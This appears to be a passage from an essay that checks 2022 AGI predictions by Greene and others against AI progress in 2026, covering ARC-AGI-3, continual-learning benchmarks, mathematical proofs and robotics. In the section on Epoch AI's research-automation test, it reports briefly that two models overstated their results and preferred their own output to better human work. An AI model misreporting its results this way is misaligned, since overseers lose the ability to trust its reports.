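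In 2026, Google attributed its progress more to resources than to new ideas. Decrypt (October 2026), in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, reported that Google DeepMind had seen steady progress on its internal index of capability. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. It reported no significant speed-up from AI doing its own research. However, The News International (November 2026), in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, reported that the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. These two explanations are hard to reconcile, and a company's explanation of its own success is weak evidence in any case.

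A more telling argument comes from Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, who led the 2020 research on scaling laws that the Gato paper cites. That research tracked how a language model's loss falls as the model, its data and its computing power grow. Perplexity is another form of the same quantity. A perplexity of eight means that a model is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. In December 2026, when OpenAI was proposing limits on AI based on perplexity, Kaplan objected in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. He also warned that limiting it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. That warning makes sense only if reinforcement learning can make a model more capable without making it much better at predicting text. Loss, as described by the early scaling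 laws, has therefore become an incomplete measure of progress.

None of this required developers to abandon neural networks, and some insiders think future advances won't require it either. In June 2025, Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, gave an interview titled "The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made", transcribed in *OpenAI’s former Head of Research, Bob McGrew* (2025). De Freitas had made the same claim three years earlier, that AGI needs no new paradigm.

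Marcus drew the opposite conclusion six months later. In *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead* (December 2025), he wrote that scaling had never made models reliable and that the field was finally admitting it. He pointed to the mood at NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, where Sutton had criticised current methods in a keynote, and to surveys in which most companies reported little return from generative AI. Poor returns may reflect how companies use a product as much as whether its design can lead to AGI. The change of opinion at NeurIPS is better evidence, but mainly against relying on size alone, which the laboratories had already stopped doing in practice. Models also kept improving quickly through 2026.

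Marcus wanted the field to turn to hybrids of neural networks and symbols. Both he and de Freitas could cite a model that writes a program and runs it to check an answer as support for their views. The network uses symbols as tools, as de Freitas said it would. The program it writes runs on the kind of hand-built software that Marcus said AI would need.

By January 2025, De Freitas was working at Microsoft AI on models that understand and generate images and interactive video. In a company profile that month, he said he had begun training neural networks over 30 years earlier because "I wanted to know how brains work." This seems at odds with Marcus's complaint that the leaders of AI don't care about the human mind. De Freitas did not revisit his thread in the profile.

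"On/offline" is the least finished item on De Freitas's list, at least if it includes learning that continues after release. In 2022, Gwern predicted that this would "just happen" once developers trained large models on live experience. He later noted that research supported the idea but that nobody yet used it in practice. In January 2026, Hassabis told Axios that Google was still exploring whether models could "continue to learn out in the wild after you finish training them" (*Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*). Sutton said in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that "all learning is continual", and he thinks continual learning should never have become a separate topic.

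## Have later models overcome the limits Greene named?

Greene wanted an AI that could "learn new things without training." That could mean learning a new task without changing the weights, learning with no earlier training, or learning during use and keeping the skill permanently. By late 2026 the best models were very good at learning with fixed weights, but still weak at keeping what they learned.

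### Learning with fixed weights

GPT-3 could already do a little of this in 2020, two years before Gato. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown and colleagues at OpenAI put a few worked examples in the model's input, and it continued the pattern. Given the definition of an invented word, it could use the word in a sentence. If these results count as a solution, Greene was wrong when he wrote that nobody had solved the problem, but the tasks were small and the examples contained everything GPT-3 needed.

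ARC-AGI-3 is a much harder test made up of 135 small video games, in which the player has to work out both the rules and the aim. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most five keys, an undo button and a click. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that random play sometimes wins it, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Scores depend on how many moves the player needs, so trying everything at random scores badly, but thinking between moves doesn't affect the score.

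The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. It tested 458 members of the public, and ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that at least two people beat each game. Across the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or about 42%. Completion ranged from all ten players on one game to two of 14 on another. To score 100%, an AI must beat every level at least as efficiently as the median person who completed it, which is better than most people managed.

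In March 2026 the leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6 reached 7.78% in July, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, and GPT-6.2 reached 100% in November. The big jump came with GPT-6 Astra in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

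These scores depend heavily on memory. In ARC Prize's standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the other, the software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses the older parts of a long session. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives standard scores for several recent models:

| Model | Best score | Score with notes only |
|---|---|---|
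| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

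The higher scores seem the fairer comparison with people, who could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. ARC Prize reports both sets of scores, and believes that a future AGI should manage with notes alone. One of Gato's limits was its short memory, which held about a third of a second of its own block-stacking.

The developers may have trained their models on similar games. The foundation believes this happened with its two earlier tests, which used static puzzles. Those puzzles represent colours as whole numbers, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, although nobody had told it the code or named the test.

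Practice on other games would help less with ARC-AGI-3. To keep the games distinct, the foundation checked whether one program could solve two of them in less than half the length of two separate solutions. If so, the games were probably too alike. A model that had practised on hundreds of games might get better at exploring and testing guesses, as people do, but it would still have to discover the rules of the next one.

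*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) shows how such learning can work outside the largest laboratories. The system uses an open-source language model, compressed to run on a single graphics card. It tries a few moves at a time and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard without training the model's weights on the test games.

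GPT-6 Astra did something similar without being told how. It invented a shorthand for each game's objects and controls and used it to write plans. In a separate trial where it could also run code, it built a maze solver for one game, then added programs for combat and for moving patrols, and checked their predictions against what happened on screen. Greene's test was about whether a machine could learn from its own experience, and in these games it can, though it does so by writing out rules, unlike a person getting a feel for a tennis racket.

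ARC Prize does not consider the result proof of AGI. The games follow fixed rules and have definite endings, and most take a person only a few minutes.

### Starting from nothing

People also bring earlier training to a new task. An adult beginner at tennis has spent years running, throwing and catching, and has a brain shaped by evolution. ARC Prize tries to make the comparison between people and models fair by using only ideas that people grasp early, such as that objects persist, that things fall and that some things pursue goals. It leaves out words, numbers and cultural symbols.

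The models still have vast amounts of training before they play the games, but size matters less than one might expect. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, the second set of static puzzles. The network is slightly smaller than the smallest version of Gato. It needed training, so it doesn't meet the literal demand, but no human player would either.

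### Learning that lasts

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI systems improve with experience, as people usually do in their first month at a job. In one task, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. A system that learns these quirks needs fewer searches for each later question. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

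To separate learning from ability, the team ran each system both with its accumulated experience and from a fresh start:

gain = (score with experience − fresh score) / (maximum score − fresh score)

If a system scores 0.2 without experience and 0.4 with it, out of a maximum of 1, its gain is 0.25, a quarter of the possible improvement. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with only its full history in context, averaged a gain of 25.4% across six fields of work. ACE, a purpose-built memory system, gained only 8.6%, at the highest cost of any system tested. A common failure was to form a wrong belief early and keep it despite feedback.

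Those were models from the first half of 2026, and later ones do better. The research group Epoch AI has models play an obscure board game ten times and counts only the last two attempts. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* says that at first, scores stayed roughly flat however often the models played. By October 2026, in one version of the experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more of the game's 21 objectives with ten playthroughs than with two. Other leading models gained two or three. GPT-6 Astra scored above the median human player on average, and it found a powerful use for one card that earlier models had missed. Epoch banned the card because it let players skip much of the strategy the test was meant to measure.

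The gains from practice also level off quickly. Extending it to 18 playthroughs made little difference. Outside reviewers found that the models' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes. Epoch accepts that its setup may understate what models can do.

Greene's objection still has force on lasting learning, because all of this learning is in notes and context while the weights stay unchanged. That may be enough for a database, but not for a skill like a tennis serve, which a player performs without consulting notes. Putting new skills into the weights is difficult because training on a new task can damage old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Rich Sutton told Sequoia Capital that it is "totally curable," but he has a stake in being right because he co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously.

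### Beyond the training library

Greene compared deep learning models to librarians who are only as good as their collections. New mathematics is a good test of that comparison, because a proof nobody has found cannot be in a model's training data.

Faisal reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. The hypothesis concerns how the prime numbers are distributed and is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which has a million-dollar prize. OpenAI produced a proof for the forced Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid moves when an outside force acts on it.

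These results refute the claim that a model can be only as good as its library. The library still matters, but human mathematicians depend on earlier work too. Faisal adds that the ARC Prize team drew from the results the limited lesson that leading models can work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has formalised them.

A model can get beyond its original data partly through reinforcement learning, with software checking the answers. Even if only 30 attempts in every thousand are correct, training on those can help the model solve harder problems in the next round. The ARC Prize Foundation describes a loop in which the model also writes the problems, which can produce millions of practice puzzles. The model then obtains its own data, as Greene said an AGI should, although engineers still set up the loop and provide the checker.

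The need for a checker is a real restriction. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate a field only if they already know enough about it and the field gives exact feedback on right and wrong answers. Mathematics meets both conditions unusually well. The paper concludes that AI reasoning, unlike human reasoning, remains tied to knowledge. Later scores on the foundation's games count against this stronger conclusion, since the games were built to need almost no prior knowledge, but the games also give clear feedback when a player wins. Sutton objects to the loop itself. He and his co-founder Khurram Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake", because the real world is far more complex than any simulator.

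AI research is a less tidy test than mathematics. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI gave two models thousands of dollars to spend on experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models, which already knew about the human method, did better but still did not fully solve the task.

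A single model can also go beyond known work on one kind of problem and do poorly on another. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about covering a network with loops so that each link is used exactly twice. Yet the same model's first scores on ARC-AGI-3 were low enough to puzzle the company. ARC Prize plans to test invention directly in ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in early 2027.

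### Reliability

Greene complained in 2022 that no system of the time could produce solid results consistently. That is no longer true on some well-defined tasks, though a model's consistency can depend on the setup. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 at every level of reasoning effort that ARC Prize tried. With notes only, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and it did twice as well with the effort set to "none" as with it set to "low".

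Small error rates compound over long tasks. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete five steps without a mistake about 86% of the time, but 50 steps only about 22% of the time. Real errors are not independent, and a model can often notice and correct a mistake, so long tasks can go better than this.

The board game that Epoch AI uses gives a rough idea of how much models' performance varies on long tasks. Leading models occasionally play it as well as the best people, but not on average.

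Greene said AI systems were unreliable because human problems often have no single solution to train towards. Models that need exact feedback face the same difficulty, because software can check a proof but can't judge whether a report has picked out the important findings. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that companies will automate new fields gradually, starting where they can assemble the data and expect a profit, because collecting knowledge and building checkers is expensive.

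Epoch found that the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which matters for training because a model with poor judgement cannot be relied on to assess its own work. Still, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, and averages of 65% and 82% suggest that the models produce useful work that needs editing. Greene was right about where the difficulty lies, but models have improved a great deal on such work, which he gave little reason to expect.

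### The robot with a racket

Greene's own example, the robot learning tennis, was physical.

DeepMind extended Gato's design in RoboCat, a 2023 model for controlling robot arms. Bousmalis and colleagues fine-tuned it on 100 to 1,000 demonstrations of a new task, had it practise, and added the practice runs to the training data for the next version. Gato had only learned to imitate existing recordings, so this was a step towards a robot that gathers its own experience, though people still had to demonstrate each new task first.

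Table tennis is closer to Greene's example. In *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (2024), D'Ambrosio and colleagues at DeepMind described a robot arm that won 13 of 29 matches against people it had never played. It beat every beginner and lost to every advanced player. The robot learned its strokes by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The team then had it play people, used records of those games to improve the simulated practice, and repeated the cycle. The robot also learned a little during each match by tracking which strokes worked against its opponent, but only after a great deal of preparation by engineers.

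Household robots have had similar success. In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence showed its π0.5 model tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. The model had learned such chores largely from robots that people steered by hand. The demonstration therefore showed familiar skills working in new rooms, while Cook's doubt about whether Gato could make a cup of tea was about new skills.

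Ying Wang, Yann LeCun and others at New York University address the problem more directly through work on world models, which predict the effects of a robot's actions. A robot may train for millions of steps and then encounter an object lighter than its model predicted. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes their method for having the model respond to such errors during planning, after its main training has ended.

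None of these robots learned a sport or a chore just by being given the equipment. Physical practice is slow and can break things, and a robot can play a million games overnight only in a simulator. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games shows that a machine can work out rules through its own actions, but those games pause while the player thinks, whereas a robot playing tennis has to respond while the ball is moving.

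### Greene since 2022

Greene now writes about quantum computing and AI. According to his Live Science profile, he also volunteers at the Center for AGI Investigations, where he looks into claims that AGI has emerged. In 2022, he complained that no institution had the authority to say when AGI had arrived.

The profile gives no new date for AGI, so Greene's guess of the early-to-mid 2100s is still the one to judge him by. A reader commenting on the Undark essay called that guess "staggeringly" pessimistic and thought that even 2030 was possible. Greene ended the essay by saying that DeepMind had "every opportunity to prove me and the other naysayers wrong", and that he deeply hoped it would.
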